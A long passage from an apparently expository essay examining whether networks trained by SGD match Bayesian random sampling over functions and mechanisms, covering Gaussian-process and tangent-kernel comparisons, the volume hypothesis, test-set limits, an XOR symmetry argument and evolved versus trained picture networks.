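∇_θ f(x) is the list of slopes of the output at x with respect to each parameter. If two images have similar lists, training on one also changes the output for the other. In an ordinary finite network, the tangent kernel Θ changes during training. As the width goes to infinity and the learning rate to zero, Θ stays at its initial value, and one can calculate the result of training without running it. The tangent kernel therefore describes gradient descent without feature learning. The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, but it describes random sampling.

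Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples each from the tangent-kernel distribution and the Gaussian process posterior for the MNIST task, and compared both with their million SGD runs. Every labelling in the tangent-kernel sample also appeared in the other two, but these labellings accounted for only 77.5% of the Gaussian process's probability and 65.8% of SGD's. Much of the tangent kernel's probability was on a single labelling with two errors.

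The Gaussian process had covered 97.70% of SGD's probability, so SGD resembled random sampling more than it resembled the idealised version of gradient descent. One explanation is that the trained networks were not quite in the frozen regime, which would favour the first half of the dilemma. The researchers instead suspected the infinitesimal learning rate, but said they were still investigating. Either explanation would account for the gap, so the gap is weak evidence about features.

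The tangent kernel's mean error was 1.69%, almost the same as the Gaussian process's 1.61%, even though the tangent kernel misses more than a fifth of the Gaussian process's probability.

### Would it be odd if they worked for different reasons?

One of the researchers argued in the forum discussion that a method flexible enough to fit almost anything should, by default, fail to generalise. Gaussian processes and trained networks are both that flexible, yet both generalise, and they correspond closely. He thought it would be strange if they generalised for completely different reasons. When a reviewer called the approximation delicate and doubted that it applied to real networks, he replied that others had used it successfully for large image classifiers such as ResNet-50.

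This is a reasonable argument for a shared cause. The most likely candidate is the one the researchers propose, a bias towards simple functions that comes from the architecture and exists before training. But networks that share a bias towards certain functions can still compute them in different ways. The infinite network labels a new image by combining the training labels according to fixed similarities, while a finite network might reach the same label through a stroke detector it learned in training. The argument makes it less likely that the match is a coincidence, but it does not help to decide between the two halves of the dilemma, since the match is real in both.

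### Sampling real networks

A finite random network that fits the data has hidden units like any trained network, so the dilemma does not arise in the same form. Mingard and colleagues ran one experiment with such networks, using the small test network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which takes seven true-or-false values and so has 128 possible inputs. They used 32 of these as training data, drew ten billion random parameter settings and kept those that fitted. The frequency of each function among the kept networks directly estimates its posterior probability, without a Gaussian process.

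These frequencies correlated with SGD's and were of a similar order of magnitude for all the target functions they tried. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did. Expectation propagation's estimates were accurate for the simplest targets but far too low for more complex ones, which supports the researchers' view that this approximation causes much of the scatter in their other plots. They had to choose target functions that random networks express fairly often, because otherwise too few samples would have fitted the training data. The test therefore covers only functions for which a strong bias towards simplicity already favours agreement.

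Other groups have asked a broader question, whether random networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) started with a toy problem with 11 training points. They added a loss term that rewarded mistakes on five test points, and SGD then found networks that fitted the training points but failed the test. Ordinary SGD does not end at such networks. Their explanation, which became known as the volume hypothesis, is that among parameter settings with low training error, those that generalise well fill a much larger region than those that don't, so almost any search method will land among them.

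Chiang and colleagues tested this with optimisers that use no gradients. One of them, guess-and-check, draws uniformly random parameters until a network labels every training example correctly. On the small training sets where this is feasible, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) also sampled random networks but reached a different conclusion. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), its random networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD on two-class tasks with at most 32 training examples. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier, more favourable result of Chiang and colleagues to how that study handled initialisation and loss normalisation. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics with much larger training sets. They found that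 typical low-loss networks often did as well as highly tuned SGD or better, although in one example the effect vanished once the network was wide enough.

### The size of the training set

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the conflict, and tested sizes in between. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, and estimated how many settings give each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

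Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate g(A, Q) of the count for each combination. It accepts a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)). This steers the walk away from combinations with high estimated counts and towards rare ones, such as a perfect fit. At each visit, the algorithm multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and starts again, until the estimates settle. Guess-and-check would almost always give the test accuracy with the highest count among perfect fits.

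They did this for three small convolutional networks on the ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These are the test accuracies for the smallest of the three, which has about 76,000 weights:

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gradient descent on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
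| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Training had a large advantage over random sampling with 30 images and a much smaller one with 300. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias dominates as data accumulate.

The trend is clearer from 30 to 300 images than from 300 to 600, where SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. Those increases were at most about a point, which is within the spread between runs. At 600 images SGD still led in all six, by 6.7 to 11.7 points. The idea that random sampling would catch up with SGD at several thousand images therefore rests on Yang and colleagues' work with ordinary weights. Pakman and colleagues could not easily have used many more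 images, since their longest run took 645 hours.

Training-set size also does not explain one disagreement, because Chiang and colleagues used small training sets too and found no clear deficit for random networks. The dispute over initialisation and normalisation is a better explanation, and the results for 30 images support Peleg and Hein.

Mingard and colleagues saw a closer match with more training data, which fits the same pattern. With 1,000 MNIST training images, the labellings in the posterior sample accounted for only about 40% of the probability of those found by Adagrad. With 5,000 and 10,000 images, the labellings found by both methods covered nearly all the posterior's probability.

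*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) estimates the volume around single trained networks and suggests why more data would help. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them. But among parameter settings that fit those 600, the region around this network is much smaller than the region around a network trained on the 600 alone, even though the second network generalises far worse. Adding data shrinks both regions, but the region around the second network shrinks faster. In two other tasks, one with points on a spiral and one in modular arithmetic, training sometimes ended in the smaller region, so volume did not always predict the outcome.

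### What theory says about random networks

The main theorem in *Deep lifts* gives a reason to expect that random networks improve with data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d computes the true function. A larger network, of width W and depth D, can contain the small one in a vast number of ways, with room for most of its other weights to vary. Given enough data, these settings together fill more volume than all the settings that fit the training set but generalise badly. *Deep lifts* proves that the error of a random network that fits n examples is then at most of the order of wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

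For noisy labels, Madhow and Wang's proof adds a small memorising component to the network that computes the true function, so that the combined network also fits the wrong labels. They say explicitly that this component exists only in the proof and that they do not expect a randomly drawn network to implement it. A theorem of this kind can show that good functions fill most of the volume by constructing one convenient way to compute them, but it leaves open how a typical network in that volume computes them.

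The effect of network size is less settled. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a product of matrices has to reproduce known measurements. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as the product gets deeper. Peleg and Hein found that extra width did not help random networks and that depth mostly hurt them. Pakman and colleagues found that width helped and that depth had mixed effects. Whether random sampling matches SGD therefore depends on which networks are compared.

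### What test accuracy leaves out

Many labellings of a test set have the same accuracy. On a two-class test with 100 images, 4,950 labellings have an accuracy of 98%, one for each pair of images that a network could get wrong. Two procedures with the same accuracy may favour different pairs, as the tangent kernel and the Gaussian process did. But two procedures that differ in average accuracy cannot have the same distribution over labellings. The results for small training sets are therefore evidence against P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S) in that range, at least for networks with two-valued weights, while equal accuracy on larger sets would be only weak evidence for it.

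These comparisons do not involve hidden units. Pakman and colleagues' random walk passes through hundreds of millions of actual networks but records only each one's training and test accuracy. The experiment with seven true-or-false inputs came closest to a test of mechanism. It covers all 128 possible inputs, so two networks with the same labelling compute the same function. Mingard and colleagues could have compared the hidden layers of the random networks that fitted the data with those of the trained networks, but they counted the networks' functions instead.

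## What a hundred test inputs leave out

The experiment with seven true-or-false inputs covered every possible input, but the MNIST experiments used only 100 images. Two networks with the same labelling agree on those images and may disagree on any others. MNIST's standard test set alone has 10,000 images, and there are 2^9,900 (about 10^2,980) ways to label the remaining 9,900.

### Why the experiments group functions

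Mingard and colleagues needed this coarse-graining, which groups networks by their answers to 100 images, to get groups with more than one member. Pixel values can vary continuously, and two networks trained from different random starts will almost never give the same answer to every possible image. If the researchers had counted functions on all images, each of their million runs would have ended at a different function. The estimate of P_SGD(f|S) would have been one in a million for each function, and none of them would have appeared in the posterior sample.

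Adding test images would make the groups finer, but the probability of each group would fall very quickly. If every image had the same 1.88% chance of error, the average for SGD on MNIST, and errors were independent, a network would label 100 images without error about 15% of the time, 200 images 2% of the time and 1,000 images about six times in a billion. For the full 10,000, the probability would be around 10^−82. Real images vary in difficulty, but the probability of any one labelling still falls roughly exponentially as the test set grows.

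Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed for a comparable result. A plot that took a million samples with 100 test images would take about a trillion with 200 and 10^24 with 400.

### Inputs outside the test set

Routes A and B, the two hand-built XOR networks, agree on all four corner points, but at (0, 0) Route A outputs 1 and Route B outputs 0. Within the square formed by the corners, they disagree wherever |x1| + |x2| is less than 1, a diamond that fills half the square.

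Testing the four corners repeatedly can't reveal this. A hundred points drawn at random from the square almost certainly would, because the chance that they all miss the diamond is about one in 10^30. What a test set can detect therefore depends on where its inputs come from as well as how many there are.

Random test inputs are much worse at detecting rare behaviour. Suppose a network behaves unusually on one input in 10,000. The chance that at least one such input appears among 100 random test inputs is

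1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. It takes about 30,000 test inputs to raise the chance to 95%. Training more networks doesn't help, because each experiment uses the same test images for every network. If those 100 images don't include the rare input, all million runs miss it. Even if they do include it, the unusual behaviour changes one digit of the labelling, which looks the same as an ordinary mistake.

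Agreement on 100 random images limits how often two networks disagree overall. If they disagreed on 3% of images, they would agree on all 100 only about 5% of the time. This is enough for the question Mingard and colleagues asked, because behaviour that affects one input in 10,000 changes the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but it is not enough to show what a network does in unusual cases.

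### Extrapolating to larger test sets

Mingard and colleagues suggest a way to estimate probabilities for test sets that are too large to sample. Errors on different images are nearly independent, so the method multiplies one factor per image. If three images have error rates of 1%, 20% and 5%, the probability of getting only the second one wrong is 0.99 × 0.20 × 0.95, or about 19%.

These products were close to the directly sampled frequencies for both the Gaussian process and SGD. By the same reasoning, if one labelling of 100 images has a probability of 10% and a labelling of another 100 has a probability of 5%, the combined labelling of all 200 should have a probability of about 0.5%.

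The check only covers labellings that are frequent enough to sample, and 100 images may be too few to show that some errors occur together. Suppose one trained network in ten mistakes every seven with a crossbar for an even digit, while the others get them all right. In a larger test set with 20 such sevens, 10% of networks would get all 20 wrong, but the product rule would give a probability of 10^−20. A set of 100 images might include only one crossed seven, so the errors would look independent.

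The extrapolation also requires the new images to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Even then, the details depend on which images are in the test set, because a few hard ones cause most of the errors. A second random set of 100 MNIST images gave a similar overall pattern, but the labelling with no errors was noticeably more probable and the most probable labelling with one error was less probable.

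The researchers have no error rates to multiply for inputs of a different kind, such as rotated digits or letters. In the forum discussion of the research, co-author Joar Skalse gave the example of a network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples alone and will not reliably copy even ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the training data never include a final 0. If the test set also contained only odd numbers, the network could score perfectly, and multiplying its error rates would not predict the failure on even numbers.

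### Does complexity on a finite set mean anything?

The researchers mostly measured a function's simplicity from a finite list of its outputs. One of their measures, Lempel–Ziv complexity, counts how many different chunks a compression algorithm has to store to reproduce the list, so a list that repeats 01 scores low and an irregular list scores high.

In the forum discussion, a reader objected that this loses the distances between inputs. Networks usually work on continuous inputs such as pixel values, where some inputs are close together and others are far apart. The reader gave the example of a bell curve centred on zero. Cutting the curve into pieces and moving some of them to around 100 million leaves its entropy, a basic measure of information, unchanged. But the scattered version is far more complex by a measure that takes distance into account, because confusing two of its pieces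 can now cause an error of 100 million.

Skalse replied that the researchers did not claim that discrete measures capture everything that matters about a network's complexity. He thought these measures were still informative because most complexity measures give similar results for most objects, so if probability falls with complexity on several computable measures, it probably falls on the ideal measure too. He added that they had to make the set of functions discrete to estimate probabilities by sampling, and he asked for suggestions for avoiding this.

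The reader answered that we can expect different measures to agree only when they apply to the same object. Converting a function on real numbers into a list of labels produces a different object, and the researchers had not explained what makes such a conversion good enough.

The objection is strongest against entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity, but Valle Pérez and colleagues also used measures that depend on the distance between inputs. For networks with true-or-false inputs, they calculated the share of inputs whose output changes when one input value is flipped, and a second measure that averages over changes to one or two values. Probability fell as complexity rose on both measures. They found a similar relation for a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, where they measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, which depends on distances between images.

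This partly answers the reader. It shows that the bias towards simplicity doesn't depend on ignoring distance, but the probabilities are still assigned to labellings of a finite set. The MNIST experiments had the same limitation. A labelling doesn't determine the outputs for nearby images, so Mingard and colleagues trained a network to reproduce each labelling before calculating its critical sample ratio. Another network with the same labelling could have had a different ratio.

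In a comment under *Parsing Chris Mingard on neural networks*, a writer who appears to be Mingard addressed a related point. He agreed that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is not the best measure here. He still thought that the theoretical bound behind the work described the relation between probability and complexity quite accurately for several other measures. The bound has the form

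P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. It is only an upper limit, so a complex function can't be very probable, but a simple one can be improbable. Skalse's copying task is an example, because copying has a very short description but is hard for an ordinary network to learn.

### Testing every possible input

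A labelling describes the whole function when the test covers every input, as in the experiments of Valle Pérez and colleagues on a seven-input network. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. They checked that the network can express almost all of them.

They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings, recorded the function that each one expressed and ranked the functions by frequency. If all functions were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. Instead, some functions occurred very often, and the frequency of the function at rank r closely followed the formula

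P(r) = 1 / (r ln N)

where N is the total number of functions, 2^128. Since ln N is about 89, the formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the tenth most common about 0.11%. It has no adjustable constants. Changing the distribution of the random parameters made little difference to the curve.

If the formula holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of ten billion covers only the top of this range, because it can't measure probabilities below one in ten billion. Even a function that appears once may be far rarer than its frequency suggests.

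The probable functions were all simple, as measured by compression, by the size of the smallest logical formula and by sensitivity to changes in the input. This bias towards simple functions helped the networks learn simple targets, but their error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and on completely random targets they did no better than guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also compared training with the posterior in this setting, and Mingard and colleagues later did so by sampling real networks.

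| | Valle Pérez and colleagues | Mingard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs, out of 128 | 118 | 32 |
| Functions that fit a training set | 2^10, or 1,024 | 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28 |
| Estimate of the posterior | Gaussian process with expectation propagation | ten billion random networks, keeping those that fit |
| Complexity of the target function (Lempel–Ziv) | 84 | 28 or 35 in the three cases plotted |
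| Result | close agreement, with some scatter | similar order of magnitude; SGD about twice as likely to find the most probable functions |

Plain SGD did not reach zero training error in the earlier comparison, so the researchers used Adam and a variant of SGD that more often selects examples the network has recently got wrong. They averaged the probability of each function over many training sets. Agreement with the Gaussian process was close when it assumed a wide spread of random weights, with a standard deviation parameter of 10, but much worse when the parameter was 1. The result therefore depends on which random networks are used as the reference.

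The later comparison gave training far more functions to choose between, but it covered only fairly simple targets. Neither experiment is decisive alone, but together they suggest that the agreement on MNIST did not come merely from grouping functions by their answers to 100 images, since some agreement remains when each function is counted separately.

The gap disappears only because the experiment restricts the inputs to 128 points. The network can compute an output for any seven real numbers, so two networks that agree on all 128 points can still differ on other inputs, as Routes A and B do at (0, 0).

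Even on the 128 points, a network's outputs don't show which algorithm it uses. A network that computes the XOR of its first two inputs by a version of Route A produces the same 128 digits as one that uses a version of Route B.

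## Why matching function probabilities leave the mechanism open

Each parameter setting has one mechanism and each mechanism computes one function, so the probability of a function is a sum over the mechanisms that compute it:

P(f|S) = Σ_m P(f, m|S)

Here P(f, m|S) is the probability that a network which fits S computes f by mechanism m. The equation holds for both the posterior and SGD, and Mingard and colleagues estimated its left-hand side for each. However that total is divided among the mechanisms on the right, the counts are the same, so further training runs only measure the total more precisely.

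Each term in the sum is P(f|S) multiplied by P(m|f, S), the share of f's probability that belongs to m. For the posterior, this share has a simple form:

P_B(m|f, S) = P(m) / P(f)

P(m) is the probability that a random network has the mechanism m. The training set S doesn't appear in the formula because random sampling uses S only to reject networks. Networks that compute the same function either all fit S or all fail to fit it, so rejection can't change the proportions among them. For a given function f, the posterior's split among mechanisms therefore depends only on the architecture and the initialisation distribution. SGD, however, uses the training examples to update the parameters at every step, so the split among runs that end at f may depend on which examples S contains.

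### Two functions and three mechanisms

Suppose only two functions, f and g, fit the data. Mechanisms m1 and m2 compute f, and mechanism m3 computes g.

| Function | Mechanism | Posterior probability | SGD probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | m1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| f | m2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| g | m3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both procedures give f a probability of 0.6 and g a probability of 0.4, so the total variation distance between them is 0 at the level of functions. At the level of mechanisms, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

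½ (|0.5 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.4|) = 0.4

Someone who saw one network's mechanism could guess with 70% accuracy whether random sampling or SGD had produced the network, whereas someone who saw only its function could do no better than chance. The distance between the two procedures' distributions over mechanisms could be as large as 0.6 if random sampling almost always reached the function f by mechanism m1 and SGD almost always reached it by mechanism m2.

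Function probabilities can match without the coincidence in this example, where SGD's preference for m2 exactly cancels its aversion to m1. Suppose that every function has a common version, with 90% of its volume, and a rare version, with 10%, and that SGD is 50 times as likely, per unit of volume, to end at a rare version as at a common one. The relative weights are 0.9 for the common version and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the rare one, so about 85% of SGD's runs end at rare versions. Because this shift is the same for every function, the functions' probabilities don't change, but the distance between mechanisms is about 0.75.

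This only requires SGD to prefer some ways of computing a function over others, regardless of which function it is. The preference need not apply equally to every function. If some functions had no rare version, SGD's probabilities for them would shift by a factor of 5.9 relative to its probabilities for functions that had one. The points for MNIST typically lie within a factor of ten of equality, so a shift of that size could pass as agreement.

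### What carries over from functions to mechanisms

Disagreement about functions does imply disagreement about mechanisms. For any set of functions, there is a corresponding set of all the mechanisms that compute them, and this has the same probability. The largest gap between two procedures over sets of mechanisms must therefore be at least as large as the largest gap over sets of functions. In symbols,

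½ Σ_m |P_B(m|S) − P_SGD(m|S)| ≥ ½ Σ_f |P_B(f|S) − P_SGD(f|S)|

because positive and negative differences can cancel when one adds up the mechanisms of a function, as they do for m1 and m2. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. It also applies between labellings and functions, and between mechanisms and parameter settings, so the distance can only grow or stay the same as the description gets finer.

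The experiment with partly random labels is therefore evidence about mechanism. The distance between the optimiser's distribution over labellings and the posterior's was at least 0.75, so the distance between their distributions over mechanisms is at least 0.75 too. This assumes that the Gaussian process approximates random networks of the width used well.

The experiments of Pakman and colleagues on networks with two-valued weights estimate the behaviour of real networks for both SGD and random sampling, so they don't rely on this assumption. With 30 MNIST training images, SGD's mean test accuracy was about 27 percentage points above that of random sampling. The mean accuracies of two procedures can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them, so the distance between SGD and random sampling is at least about 0.27 for labellings, and therefore for mechanisms.

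For MNIST with clean labels, the corresponding lower bound is only 0.02. The distance between mechanisms could be anywhere from 0.02 to nearly 1.

Function probabilities also put a ceiling on each mechanism:

P(f, m|S) ≤ P(f|S)

A mechanism can't be more probable than the function it computes, so the function probabilities rule out many mechanisms. A network that stored its 10,000 training images and answered at random on all others would get about half of the 100 test images wrong, and the posterior probability of such labellings is extremely small. SGD's mean error was 1.88%, so at most about 3.8% of runs could have had an error of 50% or higher, even if every other run were perfect. The true share is probably far smaller.

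The ceiling applies to mechanisms that each compute a single function. A loose description such as "uses stroke detectors" covers networks that compute many different functions, so its ceiling is the sum of the ceilings for all of them. The ceiling is a weak constraint when the function is probable. In the example above, m1 can have any probability from 0 to 0.6. Since f has only two mechanisms, at least one of them must have a probability of 0.3 or more, but that one can be m1 for the posterior and m2 for SGD.

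### An exact split for XOR

The function counts don't determine how the probability divides among mechanisms, so we need other information. For XOR with inputs of −1 and +1, symmetry provides it.

Suppose a network has two hidden threshold units and a threshold output unit, nine parameters in all, and its training set is the four corners. In Route A, the OR unit separates (−1, −1) from the other three corners, and the AND unit separates (+1, +1) from the other three. In Route B, one unit separates (+1, −1) from the other three, and the other unit separates (−1, +1). A unit that fires only at one corner counts here as the same as a unit that fires at every corner except that one, because both separate that corner from the rest.

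With this convention, every two-unit threshold network that computes XOR on the corners takes one of the two routes. A threshold unit divides the corners with a straight line, so it can't separate one diagonal pair from the other. If all four corners had different pairs of hidden values, each unit would fire at exactly two corners, and the hidden layer would only copy the inputs, possibly reordered or negated. One threshold unit can't compute XOR from that. So at least two corners must have the same hidden values, and therefore the same XOR answer.

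If the two mixed corners have the same hidden values, any unit that isn't constant must separate either (−1, −1) or (+1, +1) from the other three corners. The network needs one unit of each kind, because otherwise one of those two corners would have the same hidden values as the mixed ones. This is Route A. If (−1, −1) and (+1, +1) have the same hidden values instead, the same reasoning leads to Route B.

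A change of sign turns one route into the other:

1. Negate the weight from x1 to each hidden unit. The network now gives at (x1, x2) the answer it used to give at (−x1, x2). Reversing one input reverses XOR, so all four answers are now wrong.
2. Negate both output weights and the output bias. This reverses every answer, so all four are right again.

Applying the change to Route A turns the OR unit's total from x1 + x2 + 1 into −x1 + x2 + 1, which is positive everywhere except at (+1, −1). The AND unit's total becomes −x1 + x2 − 1, which is positive only at (−1, +1). Route B separates the inputs in the same two ways.

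A bell curve centred on zero gives a number and its negative the same density, so the new parameter setting is exactly as probable as the old one. Repeating the change restores the original network, so the networks that compute XOR form pairs, with one member in Route A and an equally probable one in Route B. Each route therefore has exactly half the posterior probability. If the weights and biases all come from the same bell curve, about one random network in 1,020 computes XOR.

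Gradient training preserves this symmetry if the network has a smooth activation, so that it has gradients to follow, and if the targets are −1 and +1, as in the mean-square-error experiments of Mingard and colleagues. A parameter setting and its mirror image then have the same error, and their gradients are the same apart from the changes of sign. Two runs that start at mirror-image settings therefore stay mirror images after every step, provided that any SGD batches are mirrored too. If one run ends in Route A, the other ends in Route B. The two starting points are equally likely, and so are the mirrored batches when batches are random, so training reaches both routes equally often. Smooth units may also allow solutions that belong to neither route.

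This argument does not depend on agreement between function probabilities. When the training set contains every input, P_B(f|S) and P_SGD(f|S) are both 1 for XOR by definition, because the experimenter discards any network that gets an input wrong, so their agreement is uninformative. Even if random sampling and SGD took very different numbers of attempts to reach XOR, the symmetry would still give both an equal split.

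The guarantee for SGD also depends on the training set. If the experimenter leaves out (+1, +1), the posterior still splits equally between the routes among networks that compute XOR, because that split doesn't depend on S. But the change of sign turns a training set without (+1, +1) into one without (−1, +1), which is a different task for SGD. The runs no longer pair up, so SGD's split could be uneven.

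### The same task with inputs of 0 and 1

Many programmers would encode false as 0 and true as 1. Reversing x1 then means replacing it with 1 − x1, and compensating for this means negating a unit's x1 weight and adding the old weight to its bias. The new bias has a wider spread than a bias drawn from the initialisation distribution, and it depends on the weight. The change no longer preserves probability, so the argument for an equal split fails.

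The posterior's split can still be calculated. It depends on how often a random threshold unit singles out each corner. A unit with weights w1 and w2 and bias b fires only at (0, 0) when b is positive and both b + w1 and b + w2 are negative. The chance that three such conditions on bell-curve variables all hold is

1/8 + (arcsin ρ12 + arcsin ρ13 + arcsin ρ23) / 4π

where the ρ terms are the correlations between the three quantities that have to be positive. Here those quantities are b, −(b + w1) and −(b + w2), and the correlations are −0.707, −0.707 and 0.5, which gives a probability of 1/24. The opposite unit, which fires everywhere except at (0, 0), is equally likely, so the total is 1/12, or 8.3%. The same calculation for the other corners gives these figures:

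| Corner that the unit singles out | Inputs −1 and +1 | Inputs 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| both false | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| both true | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| only x1 true | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| only x2 true | 8.8% | 7.1% |

With inputs of 0 and 1, Route A needs one unit for "both false" and one for "both true". Either unit can take either role, so the probability is 2 × 8.33% × 2.92%, or about 0.49%. Route B needs one unit for each of the two cases where only one input is true, and the probability is 2 × 7.09% × 7.09%, or about 1.01%. The output unit then has about a 3.2% chance of combining the two hidden values correctly on either route. About 33% of random networks that compute XOR therefore use Route A, and 67% use Route B.

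Changing how the inputs represent true and false moves the posterior's split from 50/50 to 33/67, while the posterior probability of XOR given the four corners is 1 in both cases. We can no longer infer SGD's split from symmetry. It might be close to 33/67 or favour Route A, and finding out would require training networks and examining their hidden units.

The image experiments had no symmetry of this kind. Mingard and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 for mean-square error and left them between 0 and 255 for cross-entropy, so reversing the sign of a nonzero pixel would produce an image that never occurs in the data. There is also no obvious change to a picture of a digit that always turns an even number into an odd one.

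### From labellings to parameter values

The review posted under *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* goes from these experiments straight to the parameters. It models training as a random draw from the initialisation distribution P[θ], followed by optimisation, and treats the result as a draw from

P[θ | θ is optimal] = (1/Z) × I[θ is optimal] × P[θ]

Here I is 1 for optimal settings and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The review calls this model "kind-of-silly" but says that the papers show it to be basically accurate. If it were accurate, the question about mechanism would be settled, because a parameter setting determines a mechanism and SGD would therefore arrive at each mechanism with about its posterior probability.

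The data don't supply the step from labellings to parameter values. Let r(θ) be SGD's probability density at a setting θ divided by the posterior's density there. Then for any labelling f,

P_SGD(f|S) / P_B(f|S) = the average of r(θ) over the settings that express f

with the posterior as the weighting in the average. The review's model requires r to be close to 1 at every setting. The experiments measured only the average for each labelling and found that it usually lies between 0.1 and 10 for the common ones. Within a labelling, r could be 50 for networks with one mechanism and close to 0 for networks with another.

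The measured agreement is some evidence that SGD matches the posterior on mechanisms. Suppose that, before the experiment, someone gave equal chances to three possibilities: SGD matches the posterior on mechanisms, only on functions, or on neither. The agreement counts against the third, so the chance of a match on mechanisms rises from one in three to at most one in two. But a match on functions alone predicts the same data, so the two remain equally likely. Someone who thinks a match on functions alone would be odd will give it a lower chance from the start, and the experiment can't correct that judgement if it is mistaken.

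*How To Think About Overparameterized Models* (2021), another forum post, makes the same claim about parameters and argues for it by counting equations. Requiring a network with k parameters to match N target values exactly gives N equations in k unknowns. If these equations have any solutions, the solutions typically form a surface with at least k − N dimensions. The fully connected MNIST network has about 1.85 million parameters and 10,000 training images, so its surface of exact solutions would have at least 1.84 million dimensions.

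The post assumes that gradient descent takes the network roughly to the nearest point on this surface. The chance of ending near a point θ* then depends on how much of the parameter space lies closest to θ* and on how dense the initialisation distribution is in that region. The post makes two approximations, which it calls "really hand-wavy", to reach the Bayesian formula. It treats the amount of space as the same for every point, which requires the surface to curve about equally everywhere. It also replaces the average density of the region with the density at θ*, on the grounds that parameters in large networks move very little during training.

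According to the post, its author hasn't seen anyone check these approximations directly. The post also says that the results of Mingard and colleagues need the approximations in order to hold robustly, and that the results do seem to hold. But those results only require the approximation errors to average out to about the same factor for each common labelling. If the surface curved more sharply around networks with one mechanism than around networks with another, the approximations would fail when used to compare the mechanisms, and the function counts might not show it.

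A commenter on the post also disputed the starting assumption. Gradient descent follows only the local slope and stores no record of its starting point, so it can take a long, curved path and end far from the nearest solution. The assumption is most plausible when parameters barely move, but in that case there is little mechanism for training to select.

Mingard and colleagues also discuss a different theoretical argument, from statistical physics. Under mild conditions, gradient descent with a small amount of random noise, equally strong in every direction, settles into a distribution over parameter settings that can be read as a Bayesian posterior. This kind of result would carry over to mechanisms because it concerns the parameters themselves. But the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD doesn't converge exactly to the posterior, and the researchers warn that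 the assumptions may hold only over prohibitively long training times.

"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" compares SGD to evolution. Many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. Simulated evolution reaches each shape about as often as randomly chosen sequences produce it, and the shapes found in nature show a similar pattern. This explains how a search that never reaches a steady state could still match random sampling. But RNA shapes correspond to a network's functions, and matching their frequencies leaves open which of the sequences for a given shape evolution finds.

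The researchers also explain the agreement in terms of functions, arguing that more training runs should reach functions with vastly larger volumes. The same reasoning could apply to two mechanisms for one function if their volumes also differed vastly, but the experiments didn't measure the volume of any mechanism. For XOR with inputs of 0 and 1, the volumes of the two routes can be calculated, and they differ by a factor of only about two.

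## Networks that agree on outputs but differ inside

The function counts don't rule out the possibility that SGD and random sampling arrive at different mechanisms. This would matter little if networks with the same outputs nearly always had the same internals. Researchers have tested whether they do by building or training networks with the same outputs and examining their internals, and the evidence is mixed.

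### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which makes it easy to see how the network builds its output.

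The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where neural networks drew the pictures. Visitors picked the ones they liked from 15 at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT made the next generation by changing the networks' weights and adding units and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that does exactly the same computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels.

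The two networks draw the same skull, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately and those computations interfere with each other.

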